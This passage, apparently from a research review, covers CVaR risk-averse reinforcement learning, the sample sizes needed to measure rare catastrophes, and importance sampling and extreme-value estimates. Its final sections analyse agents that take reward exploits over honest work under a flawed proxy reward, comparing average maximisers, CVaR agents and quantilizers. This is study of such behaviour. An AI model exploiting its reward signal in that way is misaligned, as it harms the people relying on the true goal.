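Their method, CVaR-VaR, mixes two gradients for the same goal. Since CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, the agent can raise those quantiles directly instead of averaging the worst episodes. To do this, it learns a value function that predicts every quantile of the return from each state, using all the episodes, including the good ones. It tracks the reward collected so far to work out which quantile matters at each step. Luo and Delage have no proof that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point, but its weight can shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the ordinary CVaR gradient.

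They compared it with three other repairs:

- Return capping replaces each return R with min(R, q*), where q* is the α-quantile of the returns under the optimal CVaR policy. A success then counts as at most q*, but that is still better than running out of time, so the agent can learn from it. The designer has to know or estimate q*.
- Predictive CVaR-PG multiplies each reward by the estimated probability that the episode will end in the tail.
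- The mixture-policy method combines a fixed or separately trained average maximiser with an adjustable policy. It works mainly when the two objectives favour the same action in most states.

Besides the maze, the tests included a lunar lander with a noisy reward for landing on the right, and a balancing pendulum with noisy rewards on one side. Both used α = 0.2, and each method had ten training runs.

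| Method | Maze | Lunar lander | Pendulum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR policy gradient | Failed | Learned slowly | Learned slowly, mostly avoided noise |
| Predictive CVaR-PG | Improved, then failed | Failed | High return, often entered noisy side |
| Return capping | High return, safe path in some runs only | High return, didn't reliably land left | High return, often entered noisy side |
| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than the CVaR gradient | Faster than the CVaR gradient only |
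| CVaR-VaR | Safe path | Landed left almost always | High return, avoided noise |

In the pendulum task, two methods designed for CVaR learned to balance well but didn't consistently avoid the noise. They would rate highly on average return alone. The added noise in the lander and pendulum tasks has a mean of zero, so an average maximiser may choose the quiet side by chance. The maze is the stronger test because its safe route takes extra steps.

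Luo and Delage left out two popular running-robot tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah. Agents could earn high returns there while wandering near the start, which made it hard to say what risk-averse behaviour would look like. They say that designing environments with a clear and relevant risk-averse objective is a research problem in its own right.

### Training on one measure and scoring on another

A learner can also score well on its own objective but poorly on the evaluator's. Trinh and colleagues built their planners for nested CVaR but scored them on static CVaR. The mismatch matters little for a simple shortcut, but the two measures can disagree sharply when a disaster requires several unlikely events in a row.

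Suppose a shortcut leads to a loss of 100 only if two parts fail one after the other, each with probability 0.05. A detour always costs 10. At α = 0.05, the shortcut looks very different under each measure:

| Measure | Loss on the shortcut | Loss on the detour | Better route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.25 | 10 | Shortcut |
| Static CVaR | 5 | 10 | Shortcut |
| Nested CVaR | 100 | 10 | Detour |

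Static CVaR multiplies the disaster's probability of 0.0025 by 20, giving 5%. Nested CVaR multiplies the probability of each failure by 20, so it treats both failures as certain. An agent that perfectly optimises nested CVaR therefore takes the detour, and scores worse than an average maximiser on both static CVaR and the average. An agent that perfectly optimises static CVaR takes the shortcut, as an average maximiser does, so matching behaviour doesn't mean its training failed.

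Static CVaR can be more cautious than nested CVaR. In the earlier example of a shortcut with two separate 2% chances of a fall, static CVaR gave the fall more weight. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the mismatch by assuming nested agents are too careful.

An agent's return predictions can also fail to match its own behaviour. The QR-DQN variant that used CVaR only when acting had learned to predict returns for a policy that maximises the average. Choosing by CVaR changed its later actions as well as its current one, so the predictions no longer described what it would do. Its final CVaR in the Guarded Maze was −39, slightly worse than the score for never reaching the goal.

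### Finding the cause

In a small environment, the most useful check is to compute the optimal policy for each objective before training, with the same version of CVaR used in the results. If the policies are the same, as in CliffWalking, results from that environment cannot distinguish the objectives, whichever learner is used. In a larger environment, it helps to score a few hand-written policies under each objective, such as taking the short route, taking the safe route and standing still.

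These scores also help diagnose the learner, even when the true optimum is unknown. In the Guarded Maze, a hand-written policy that takes the long path would show that a CVaR of −32 is far from the best possible. If a trained agent scores well below a simple policy on its own training objective, the learner has failed, and the agent's behaviour is poor evidence about what that objective favours. If the agent scores well on its training objective but badly on the reported one, the two measures don't match.

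An experimenter can detect blindness to success by recording how many episodes contribute to each update and how many share the lowest return. For GCVaR in the maze, the number of contributing episodes fell to zero after about 10 updates. Recording the route taken in each episode would also show whether the agent had ever tried the safe route. If it hadn't, the problem is exploration, and a different gradient may not fix it.

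Running the same algorithm at α = 1, with the same network and training budget, gives a baseline. If the algorithm also fails at α = 1, risk aversion probably isn't the main cause. Comparing two smaller values of α that have the same optimal policy, as in the lava grid, shows whether learning gets harder as α shrinks.

Evaluators need to inspect each training run separately. In Godbout and colleagues' averaged maps at p = 0.1, IQN-CVaR looked slightly overcautious at α = 0.01, but in eight of the ten runs the agent had learned to wait at a wall.

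## How many episodes it takes to measure a rare catastrophe

An evaluation with too few episodes can fail to show that two agents have learned different policies. This is most likely when the policies differ in their risk of a rare catastrophe, because most small samples don't contain one.

### The chance of seeing a catastrophe

If each episode has a probability p of catastrophe, n independent episodes contain none with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.001, 128 episodes (the number used for each final score in CRAX) contain no catastrophe 88% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, an evaluator needs about 3,000 episodes. In general, the number needed is about 3/p, since e^−3 is about 0.05.

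Conversely, if n episodes pass without a catastrophe, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. A policy with no catastrophes in 128 episodes might still have one every 43 episodes on average.

Measuring the probability p of a catastrophe takes far more episodes than seeing one. After n episodes, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 catastrophes, or 100/p episodes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models, where measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 this precisely takes about 10 million trials.

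| Probability per episode | Chance that 128 episodes miss it | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one | Episodes for a 10% standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 59 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 28% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 88% | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 29,956 | about 1 million |

Comparing two agents also takes many episodes. If one fails with probability 0.001 and the other 0.0005, an experimenter needs about 47,000 episodes of each for an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference.

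### Error in the estimated CVaR

If the catastrophe in the simple shortcut example has p = 0.001 and a loss of 1,000, the shortcut has an average loss of 1 and a CVaR loss of 20 at α = 0.05. The detour always has a loss of 10, so in principle the environment separates an agent that maximises average return, which takes the shortcut, from a CVaR agent, which takes the detour.

Suppose an experimenter runs each agent for 128 episodes, so the worst 5% is 6.4 episodes. In 88% of evaluations the average maximiser has no catastrophe, so its estimated CVaR loss is 0 and the CVaR agent looks worse on the measure it optimises. In the other 12% the estimate is at least 1,000/6.4, or about 156, so no single evaluation gives an estimate near the true value of 20.

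Recording each agent's route would show the difference here, but not in a complex simulator where nobody knows how often a given policy will crash.

A smaller α makes the estimate depend on even fewer episodes. At α = 0.01, the tail of a 128-episode sample holds 1.28 episodes, so the worst episode has 78% of the weight.

The error is smaller when bad outcomes are common and vary smoothly. An episode's excess is the amount by which its loss exceeds the tail's cutoff, or 0 if it isn't in the tail. The standard error of the CVaR is about the standard deviation of the excess divided by α√n. In the original Guarded Maze, where the tolls in the worst 5% average 76.4, the standard error is about 200/√n, which is 18 for 128 episodes and 2 for 10,000.

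### Episodes and training runs

Results vary between episodes of one trained policy and between policies trained with different random seeds. More seeds don't make up for too few episodes per policy. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on the easiest CRAX tasks and measured the 95% confidence interval for its average score. The interval's half-width fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 22% with five. A narrower interval helps rank average scores, but it would narrow in the same way if every policy could cause a rare catastrophe that didn't occur in any evaluation episode.

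Pooling episodes across seeds helps only a little. Ten policies with 128 episodes each give 1,280 episodes, and a catastrophe with p = 0.001 still has about a 28% chance of never appearing in them. Pooling also hides which policies are dangerous, which matters to anyone choosing one to deploy. A pooled rate of 0.1% could mean that each of the ten policies fails once in 1,000 episodes, or that nine never fail and one fails once in 100.

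The rule of three also applies to training seeds. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous policy, there is a 35% chance that none of ten seeds will produce one, and 29 seeds are needed for a 95% chance of at least one.

The catastrophe in the shortcut example changes the mean return by 1 point, which ordinary variation could easily hide. The interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, is worse at revealing catastrophes. Applied to episodes, it is 10 both for a policy that always returns 10 and for one that returns −1,000 a fifth of the time and 10 otherwise. Researchers more often apply it to the average scores of whole training runs, which discards the worst quarter of the runs.

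### Oversampling risky conditions

If the evaluator controls the conditions of each episode, they can make dangerous ones more common and then correct for this. The method, importance sampling, has four steps:

1. Write down the ordinary distribution P of the conditions, such as the weather or another driver's behaviour.
2. Choose a distribution Q under which dangerous conditions are more common, and run the agent in conditions drawn from Q.
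3. Give each episode the weight P/Q, the ratio of its conditions' probabilities under the two distributions.
4. To estimate the catastrophe's probability, add the weights of the episodes with a catastrophe and divide by n. To estimate CVaR, sort the episodes from worst to best and treat each weight divided by n as that episode's probability.

Suppose a hidden fault is present in 0.1% of episodes, and the catastrophe on the shortcut happens exactly when the fault is present. The evaluator puts the fault in half of the episodes instead, so each episode with a fault has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. With 128 episodes, about 64 contain a catastrophe, and the estimate is about 64 × 0.002/128 = 0.001. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 128,000 episodes to match that precision.

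Greenberg and colleagues used the same kind of weighting to train CeSoR. In the Driving Game, their sampler learned to make the leading car turn and brake hard more often, until the average training episode was about as bad as the worst 1% of ordinary ones. They limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. An evaluator shouldn't copy this limit, because in the example above it would raise the weight of each catastrophe from 0.002 to 0.2 and multiply the estimated risk by 100.

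The method depends on knowing P. If the fault really occurs in 0.5% of episodes, the estimate will be a fifth of the true value, however many episodes the evaluator runs. The method also depends on Q covering every way to fail. A common safeguard is to draw a share λ of the episodes from P, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does to certify failure probabilities. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, which limits how much one surprising failure can change the estimate. Unsuspected failures are still hard to find, though. With λ = 0.1, an evaluation of 1,000 episodes includes about 100 drawn from P, and these have about a 90% chance of missing a catastrophe with p = 0.001.

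### Learning where an agent fails

An evaluator often doesn't know which conditions are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict failure from the starting conditions. One of their agents was a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, which left too few failures for the predictor to learn from. They therefore trained the predictor on failures from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often.

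To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median number of episodes before the first failure, across five agents in each domain.

| Domain | Random testing | Predictor-guided search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

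For the humanoid, this cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replaying the conditions that had caused failures during training was less reliable. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions but still failed under others.

To estimate how often failures occur, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew starting positions from a distribution Q proportional to P√f, where P is the ordinary distribution of starting positions and f is the predicted probability of failure. The square root appears because a dangerous starting position doesn't always lead to failure, so the evaluator also has to sample moderately dangerous ones. On the humanoid task, this method needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. This 34-fold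 reduction is much smaller than the reduction for finding a single failure.

They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 had never failed, so the evaluator had no basis for choosing among them. The policy chosen with the predictor's help was more than three times as robust.

This approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to how the final agent fails. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor directs testing toward the wrong situations. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at worst doubles the number of episodes.

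He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, also trained a failure predictor, but on outcomes from the policy they were improving. They used the predictor to collect harder training scenarios for a simulated four-legged robot and estimated the robot's failure rate with importance weights. The rate fell from about one in 2,800 runs to about one in 6,800. They did the same with a real robot arm that picks up a banana, and its estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%. That estimate comes from 50 trials with very unequal weights. Their effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 12 equally weighted trials, and He and colleagues call the result imprecise.

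Kim and colleagues learned Q from the tested model's failures. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. They sampled versions in rounds, shifting Q towards the values that appeared in versions the model got wrong. In the best case, where one value of one number accounted for 81% of the model's errors on the problem, this needed 156 times fewer trials than uniform sampling. Where errors were spread more evenly, the gain was often less than a factor of 2, and sometimes there was none.

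Their method can't start until ordinary sampling has found some failures, because Q doesn't change without them. Uesato and colleagues rejected the same technique for the humanoid for this reason. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure.

### Extrapolating the tail

Sometimes nobody knows which conditions to oversample. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) give the example of large portfolios of complicated financial contracts. Their paper, *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, uses extreme value theory to estimate very bad losses from moderately bad ones.

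For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u that is high but that many of the observed losses exceed.
2. Subtract u from each loss above it to get the excesses.
3. Fit σ and ξ to the excesses.
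4. Let s be the fraction of losses above u, divided by α. For ξ between 0 and 1, the CVaR of the loss is u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ).

With 2,000 episodes and α = 0.002, a direct estimate of CVaR averages only the four largest losses. If a tenth of the losses exceed the threshold u, a generalized Pareto fit to the tail uses 200. But the resulting CVaR estimate is sensitive to the fitted shape parameter ξ. With u = 50 and scale σ = 20, the CVaR is about 291 at ξ = 0.3, 399 at ξ = 0.4 and 576 at ξ = 0.5. With 200 excesses, the usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.1, so errors of this size are normal.

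The choice of threshold u also matters, because the Pareto approximation may not hold if u is too low and few excesses remain if it is too high. Davar and colleagues tested 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile, and used the direct average if none gave a good fit.

They used the estimate to train policies. In the first test, the losses followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, which is the ideal case. Training approached the best policy faster than it did with direct averaging, especially when the tail was heavy. In the second test, a bank has sold an option and trades to offset its possible losses. They found the best policy at α = 0.001 by brute force, simulating a million price paths for each candidate policy. With 1,000 or 10,000 paths per update, the extreme-value method came closer to this policy than direct averaging did, but neither method converged to it.

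In October 2026, Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended the method to neural networks in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. They trained two otherwise identical hedging policies at α = 0.001, one with the direct average and one with the extreme-value estimate. They tested both on ordinary price paths and on paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payoffs.

| Hedging loss | Direct average | Extreme-value estimate |
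| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, 100,000 ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, ordinary paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Largest, ordinary paths | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Mean, 3,000 extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The difference of 7.46 on extreme paths changes the overall mean by less than 0.01, so it is hard to detect with 100,000 ordinary paths. Collecting the 3,000 extreme paths took roughly 3 million simulations. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the result doesn't imply an equal reduction in risk under ordinary market conditions. The two samples are also hard to reconcile for the policy trained on the direct average. About 100 of the ordinary paths should be extreme, and about five of those should have losses above 49.22, but the largest loss among all the ordinary paths was 50.09. The chance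 of a maximum that low is about 1%.

Extrapolation assumes that the worst losses continue the pattern of the moderately bad ones. This is plausible for market movements, but much less so for many robots. If a robot's ordinary losses come from small bumps and its catastrophe is a battery fire, more data on bumps won't help predict the loss from a fire. Stachowicz and Levine's off-road car had this problem, since its crashes formed a separate cluster of returns. On the simple shortcut, a sample without a catastrophe contains only losses of 0, so there are no excesses to fit.

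### Tail-Influence Sampling

Evaluators can also save time by simulating only the relevant segments of an episode. In the earlier shortcut example, a disaster required two parts to fail in a row, each with probability 0.05. If evaluators can restart the simulator just before each part might fail, they can estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them. With 400 samples of each, the result is about as precise as an estimate from 4,000 complete episodes.

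Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, work out how to divide a fixed number of samples among the states and actions. Their September 2026 method evaluates a fixed policy as follows:

1. In a small pilot, sample what happens next a few times for every pair of state and action, and fit a model of the environment.
2. Use the model to calculate the distribution of returns and its tail cutoff.
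3. For each pair, calculate how much the CVaR estimate would change with each observed outcome. The standard deviation of these changes, σ, is the pair's tail influence.
4. Divide most of the remaining samples in proportion to σ and spread the rest evenly.
5. Fit the model again, using only the new samples, and calculate its CVaR.

The rule in step 4 minimises the expected squared error, which is approximately the sum of σ²/n over all pairs, where σ is a pair's influence and n is its number of samples. If two pairs have influences of 1 and 3, giving the second three times as many samples cuts the squared error by 20% compared with an equal split. If only one pair in ten has any influence, the best split cuts the error by 90%.

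On a slippery version of CliffWalking at α = 0.1, Tail-Influence Sampling had a mean squared error 76% lower than sampling complete episodes with the same number of steps, and 41% lower than sampling each pair according to how often the policy visits it. But the pilot can increase the error. When Bourigault and colleagues built a problem in which every pair mattered equally, the method's squared error was four to five times that of uniform sampling.

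A pilot can also miss a rare outcome. The method then gives that pair a low influence and few further samples, so the mistake tends to persist. This seems to have happened in tests where language models repeatedly reviewed their own answers, and the method did worse than uniform sampling for two of the six models. To address this, Bourigault and colleagues average the influence-based shares with shares based on visits. This reduced the squared error for both models to less than a tenth of uniform sampling's, but it can't help if the policy also rarely visits the dangerous pair.

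There is a further limit for very rare catastrophes. If all returns below the maximum have a total probability of less than α, they all fall in the tail, and CVaR is a simple function of the mean:

CVaR_α = (mean − (1 − α) × maximum)/α

On the shortcut, this gives (−1 − 0)/0.05 = −20. Estimating the tail is then the same problem as estimating the mean, so a method that targets the tail has no advantage. Bourigault and colleagues confirmed this on financial questions where errors were mostly this rare. A version based on the mean was clearly more accurate in 15 of 16 settings.

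The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, and its guarantees assume a finite number of states. Most physical robots meet neither condition.

### What an evaluation should report

The arithmetic suggests a minimum standard for any claim about tail risk:

- **Enough episodes to see the catastrophe.** The designer of a tail-risk environment usually knows the catastrophe's probability p under the risky policy, so each trained policy should run for at least 3/p episodes. Estimating the probability to within about 10% takes 100/p.
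- **Enough episodes in the tail.** A reasonable minimum is 100, which means 2,000 episodes in total at α = 0.05 and 10,000 at α = 0.01. If losses beyond the cutoff are roughly exponential, the standard error is then about 14% of their average distance from the cutoff.
- **Counts as well as averages.** The report should give the number of catastrophes with a confidence interval. If there were none, it should state the upper limit of 3/n.
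- **Separate results for each training run.** These should include the CVaR and the number of catastrophes for the worst run.
- **Details of any reweighting or extrapolation.** For importance sampling, readers need P, Q and the largest weight. For extreme value theory, they need the threshold and the range of CVaR values that the uncertainty in ξ allows.

Running 3,000 episodes is feasible in simulation. The longest CRAX episodes have 2,000 steps, so 3,000 of them take 6 million steps, a little over 1% of the 500 million that Tomilin and colleagues used to train each policy. On a physical robot, 3,000 episodes may be too many to run, and after 50 trials without a failure an evaluator can say only that the failure rate is probably below 6%.

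## Does robustness to bad luck carry over to a wrong reward?

Robustness to bad luck generally does not carry over to a wrong reward. A CVaR agent prepares for unlucky outcomes, but it uses the proxy reward to judge how bad each outcome is. If the proxy gives a harmful outcome a high score, the agent has no reason to avoid it. Risk aversion can still keep an agent away from an exploit whose proxy returns vary a lot, so how much it helps depends on how common such exploits are.

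### What CVaR guards against

The dual form of CVaR shows what a CVaR agent is robust to:

CVaR_α(Z) = min E[ξZ], over all ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The imagined adversary multiplies each outcome's probability by ξ, and E[ξ] = 1 means that the new probabilities still sum to 1. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/α until they total 1, and to set the rest to 0. The expected value under the new probabilities is then the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes.

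Suppose a job pays 12 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.25 the largest multiplier is 4, so the adversary raises the probability of earning nothing from 0.1 to 0.4. The average falls from 10.8 to 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, which is the job's CVaR.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of this for tasks with many steps. The adversary can multiply the probability of each transition by some factor, as long as the product of the factors along any path is at most 1/α. A policy's worst expected return under such changes equals its static CVaR.

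This explains why static and nested CVaR gave such different results in the earlier example of two parts that must both fail. Under static CVaR, the adversary has a single budget of 20. It can use the whole budget to make the first failure certain, but the second then keeps its 5% probability. Under nested CVaR, it gets a new budget at every step, so it can make both failures certain.

This gives a guarantee against simulator errors. If no path is more than 20 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, a policy's real expected return is at least its simulated CVaR at α = 0.05. The equivalence holds for any fixed policy, so the flaw that later work found in the 2015 planning method doesn't affect it. Rigter and colleagues extended the result to agents that don't know which environment they are in. The adversary then splits one budget between making bad environments more likely and making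 bad transitions within them more likely.

In both results the adversary changes only probabilities, not the reward function. The reweighted average therefore can't fall below the lowest proxy return the policy can produce. If an exploit always returns 9 on the proxy and −100 on the true reward, its proxy CVaR is 9 at every α.

### Three cases

Suppose an agent chooses between honest work and an exploit. The proxy reward is correct for honest work, but the exploit's true return is always −100.

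| Case | Proxy return, honest work | Proxy return, exploit | Average maximiser | CVaR agent, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No randomness | 12 | 15 | Exploits | Exploits |
| Risky honest work | 12 (90%), 0 (10%) | 9 | Works honestly | Exploits |
| Risky exploit | 9 | 12 (90%), 0 (10%) | Exploits | Works honestly |

With no randomness, CVaR equals the mean, so both agents take the exploit, as in the box-pushing gridworld.

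When honest work is risky, its mean reward is 10.8, so the average maximiser prefers it to the exploit's certain reward of 9. Honest work yields nothing in the worst tenth of episodes, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0. Risk aversion therefore leads the CVaR agent to choose the exploit, which has a true return of −100. Any CVaR agent with α below 0.4 makes the same choice.

The average maximiser's good behaviour is fragile, since it would take any exploit with a guaranteed reward above 10.8. But for the CVaR agent at α = 0.1, any guaranteed reward above 0 is enough.

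When the exploit is risky, the choices reverse, and the CVaR agent works honestly. It avoids the exploit because of the risk, so its choice only looks like robustness to a wrong reward. The true return of −100 plays no part in the decision, and the agent would still avoid the exploit if the true return were +100.

The last two cases use the same pair of payoffs with the labels swapped, so whether risk aversion helps depends on whether exploits have more variable proxy returns than honest work. The gridworlds suggest that exploits often have less variable returns. The bucket in the tomato-watering world hides the random drying of the plants, and the button in the off-switch world removes the risk of interruption. An exploit that gives the agent control of its reward signal will usually make the signal steadier. But an exploit that depends on a rare software glitch, or that a supervisor sometimes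 catches and penalises, could be much riskier than honest work.

### The best case for carry-over

The best argument that robustness carries over is that exploits may lie in situations with little data. A learned proxy is more likely to be wrong there, and estimates of its value also vary more. An agent that penalises this variation might therefore avoid many exploits without identifying them.

Singha's method of discounting uncertain rewards assumes such a link between disagreement and reward error. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also supports the idea. It compares an ordinary policy with one that favours actions whose estimated reward is high relative to its variance. In simulations, the variance-aware policy had less variable returns, and its advantage was larger when the reward variances ranged from 3 to 100 than when they ranged from 3 to 10. The ordinary policy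 may still earn more when the reward estimates are accurate.

Both methods use a measure of uncertainty about the reward itself. A CVaR agent sees only the distribution of returns, so disagreement about the reward affects it only if that disagreement makes returns vary. Suppose honest work earns a sure 9, while 90% of human raters would give the exploit 15 and the other 10% would give it −20. The average rating is 11.5, so an average maximiser exploits. What a CVaR agent does at α = 0.1 depends on how the designer collects the ratings:

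- If one randomly chosen rater scores each whole episode, the exploit's CVaR is −20 and the agent works honestly.
- If the designer averages the ratings before training, the exploit returns a sure 11.5 and the agent takes it.
- If a different random rater scores each of 100 steps, with each rating worth a hundredth as much, most of the disagreement cancels out within an episode. The CVaR is about 9.6, so the agent takes the exploit.

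Language models are usually closer to the case where the designer averages the ratings. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to the scores of an existing reward model. As *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the tail then consists of the lowest-scoring responses. If the reward model gives each response a single score, a response it badly overrates will score among the best, far from the tail.

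Random noise in the reward can make a CVaR agent less robust than an average maximiser. Suppose one task takes 25 steps and has a true return of 20, while another takes 100 steps and has a true return of 25. The reward signal adds independent noise at each step, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise doesn't change the averages, so the average maximiser correctly picks the longer task. But at α = 0.05, the CVaR is about 9.7 for the short task and 4.4 for the long one. The CVaR agent picks the worse task because it treats errors in the signal as real losses.

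### What the experiments show

An experiment by Chow and colleagues comes closest to showing that robustness to bad luck carries over to a wrong reward. A simulated vehicle crossed a grid with 80 obstacles, with a penalty of 1 for each move and 40 for a collision, which also ended the run. Each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. They computed policies on the original map, then shifted each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times.

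| Agent | Failed runs (of 400) | Average cost of successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average maximiser | More than 120 | 18.137 |
| CVaR, α = 0.11 | 5 | 18.878 |

Chow and colleagues describe the shifted obstacles as modelling errors. One can also read them as small reward errors, since some cells that looked free actually cost 40. On that reading, caution about luck did protect the agent from a wrong reward, and it raised the cost of successful runs by only 4%. (The 400 runs used only 20 different maps, so the failure rates are less certain than the number of runs suggests.)

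The protection probably depended on where the errors were. Every error was next to a mapped obstacle, and random slips gave the CVaR agent a reason to keep away from those obstacles. The slips would have given it no reason to avoid an obstacle missing from the map, or an open area where the map wrongly showed a bonus.

Some methods do protect against both changed rewards and changed transitions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises average reward plus a bonus for unpredictable actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that maximising this objective also maximises the worst return over a set of rewards that aren't too far below the training reward. They used this result to prove that the method is also robust to changed transitions, provided the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward.

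Their proof goes from reward errors to transition errors. The opposite direction is harder because not every change in rewards can be rewritten as a change in probabilities. Doubling an outcome's probability has the same effect on its contribution to an average as doubling its reward, so one can rewrite a change in probabilities as a change in rewards. But if a reward is certain to be 9, no change in probabilities can make it −100.

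The protection against wrong rewards is also limited. Suppose the proxy reward is 8 for honest work and 9 for an exploit. With an entropy weight of 1, a maximum-entropy agent takes the exploit 73% of the time. Raising the weight to 10 lowers this only to 52%, and the agent is then choosing almost at random. That is reasonable protection if the proxy is wrong by 1 or 2 points, but very little if the exploit's true reward is −100.

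Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, studied CVaR agents that learn their reward from people's comparisons between episodes, when an adversary reverses up to C of the K comparisons. They proved an upper bound on the agent's regret, its total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy. The main term for estimation error grows with √(K/α), while the term for reversed comparisons grows with C/α. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 therefore multiplies the estimation term by about 4.5 and the reversal term by 20.

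CVaR gives episodes in the tail up to 1/α times their normal weight, so a reward error there also counts up to 1/α times as much. This is an upper bound, not a measured effect, but it doesn't support the idea that a more risk-averse agent copes better with incorrect rewards.

Ni and Lai's defence gives less weight to comparisons for which the current reward estimate is uncertain. In a small artificial task with α = 0.2 and 20 reversed comparisons in 6,000, this reduced regret from about 5,400 to about 2,650. Both agents maximised CVaR, so the gain came from how they estimated the reward. The experiment didn't include an agent that maximised average return. The theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it doesn't cover a reward that omits something important.

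No published experiment seems to measure robustness to both bad luck and a systematically wrong reward in the same CVaR agents, though a limited search could have missed one. Javed and colleagues included an imitation method that applies CVaR to luck in their tests of uncertain rewards, but the method failed with or without CVaR.

Some of the tools for such an experiment already exist. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of more than 60 tasks where experimenters can disturb the agent's observations, rewards, actions or surroundings. Adding random noise to the reward would mostly test robustness to another kind of luck, but the suite also allows adversarial disturbances, which could represent a systematic error if they always inflated the reward for the same harmful behaviour.

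### CVaR agents and quantilizers

The limit on a quantilizer resembles the adversary's limit in the dual form of CVaR, but the two lead to different guarantees.

| | CVaR agent | Quantilizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | The adversary can make an outcome at most 1/α times as likely | The agent can make an action at most 1/q times as likely |
| Starting point | The modelled probabilities of outcomes | A trusted distribution of actions |
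| Guarantee | A minimum expected proxy return if the model is wrong within the limit | Expected harm at most 1/q times that of the base distribution |
| Assumption about reward | The proxy is correct | Any harm the proxy omits is non-negative |
| Effect of a smaller α or q | More caution | Less caution |

The quantilizer's guarantee covers harm from both bad luck and a flawed proxy. But at q = 0.1, the designer needs a base distribution safe enough that a tenfold increase in harm would be acceptable.

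Suppose the base distribution chooses the exploit 1% of the time and honest work the other 99%. The table gives each agent's average true return in the three cases.

| Case | Average maximiser | CVaR agent, α = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No randomness | −100 | −100 | 0.8 |
| Risky honest work | 10.8 | −100 | 10.8 |
| Risky exploit | −100 | 9 | −1.9 |

The quantilizer takes the exploit 10% of the time when the exploit has the highest average proxy reward, and never when honest work does. It avoids the worst averages, but in two of the cases it still causes serious harm in a tenth of episodes. The CVaR agent does better than the quantilizer when the exploit is risky.

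A designer could combine the two methods by quantilizing over actions ranked by the CVaR of their proxy return. The harm bound would still hold, because its proof doesn't depend on how the agent ranks its actions. When the honest work is risky, this agent would take the exploit 10% of the time and average −0.3, compared with −100 for the plain CVaR agent.

Liu and colleagues' max-min method is more like quantilizers than like CVaR over random outcomes, because it penalises moving away from a reference policy.

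### A four-cell test

An experimenter could test whether robustness carries over by varying both whether a guard may appear in the Guarded Maze and whether the proxy reward contains an error. This gives four versions of the maze, or cells.

In the original maze, Greenberg and colleagues give the agent 16 points for reaching the goal. Judging from their average returns, the short route takes about 6 steps and the long route about 14. For a clearer test, suppose the agent always starts in the same place and the long route takes 20 steps.

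- The short route returns 10 without a guard. With a possible guard it has an average of 3.6 and a CVaR of −66.4 at α = 0.05, which is close to the 4 and −63 that Greenberg and colleagues measured for their average maximiser.
- The long route always returns −4.
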